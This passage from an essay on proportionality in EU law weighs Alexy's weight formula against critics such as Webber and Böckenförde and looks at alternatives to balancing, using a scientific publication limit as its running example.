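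Alexy accepts that his method involves moral reasoning. In the *Titanic* case, calling the harm to the officer serious required an argument that the word was humiliating. The formula shows judges where they need such an argument, but they have to make it themselves.

Webber (2010) argues in *Proportionality, balancing, and the cult of constitutional rights scholarship* that the vocabulary of cost and weight conceals more than it reveals about rights. He also notes that most constitutions and international conventions do not mention proportionality or balancing. The Charter does mention proportionality, in Article 52(1), so a judge in Luxembourg cannot ignore it. Webber's warning about concealment is still useful, because a W of 0.5 for the market licence looks like a finding but rests on contestable judgments about the rank of the freedom to conduct a business and the quality of the evidence.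 A government that filed the number without explaining those judgments would give the court very little to review.

Critics also disagree about whether balancing gives rights too little force or too much. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* contrasts the worry that it deprives rights of their force with the German jurist Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde's worry that it lets courts take over decisions that belong to parliaments. Alexy answers Böckenförde that a tie at 1 leaves the choice to the legislator. Ties give the EU legislature a good deal of room in the scored examples, but some of that room comes from rounding, since the coarse scale makes ties fairly common.

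A challenger who proved that the formula was incoherent would still have to show what was wrong with the judges' own reasoning. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that Alexy's theory describes the German court's practice only in part and fits particularly badly where the court strikes a statute down. The European courts do not calculate scores when they weigh rights.

It is harder to say what a court should do instead of balancing. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* argues that criticism of balancing matters in practice only if there are convincing alternatives, and examines several. One is to stop after suitability and necessity. In the running example, the publication limit might then be upheld on weak evidence, because nothing milder than secrecy would be equally effective against the spread of a dangerous method, and no judge could go on to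 hold that the harm of silencing a scientist outweighed the benefit. Another alternative is a categorical rule, such as a ban on ever suppressing scientific findings. That rule would protect Hertel's article on microwave ovens, but also working instructions for an engineered epidemic.
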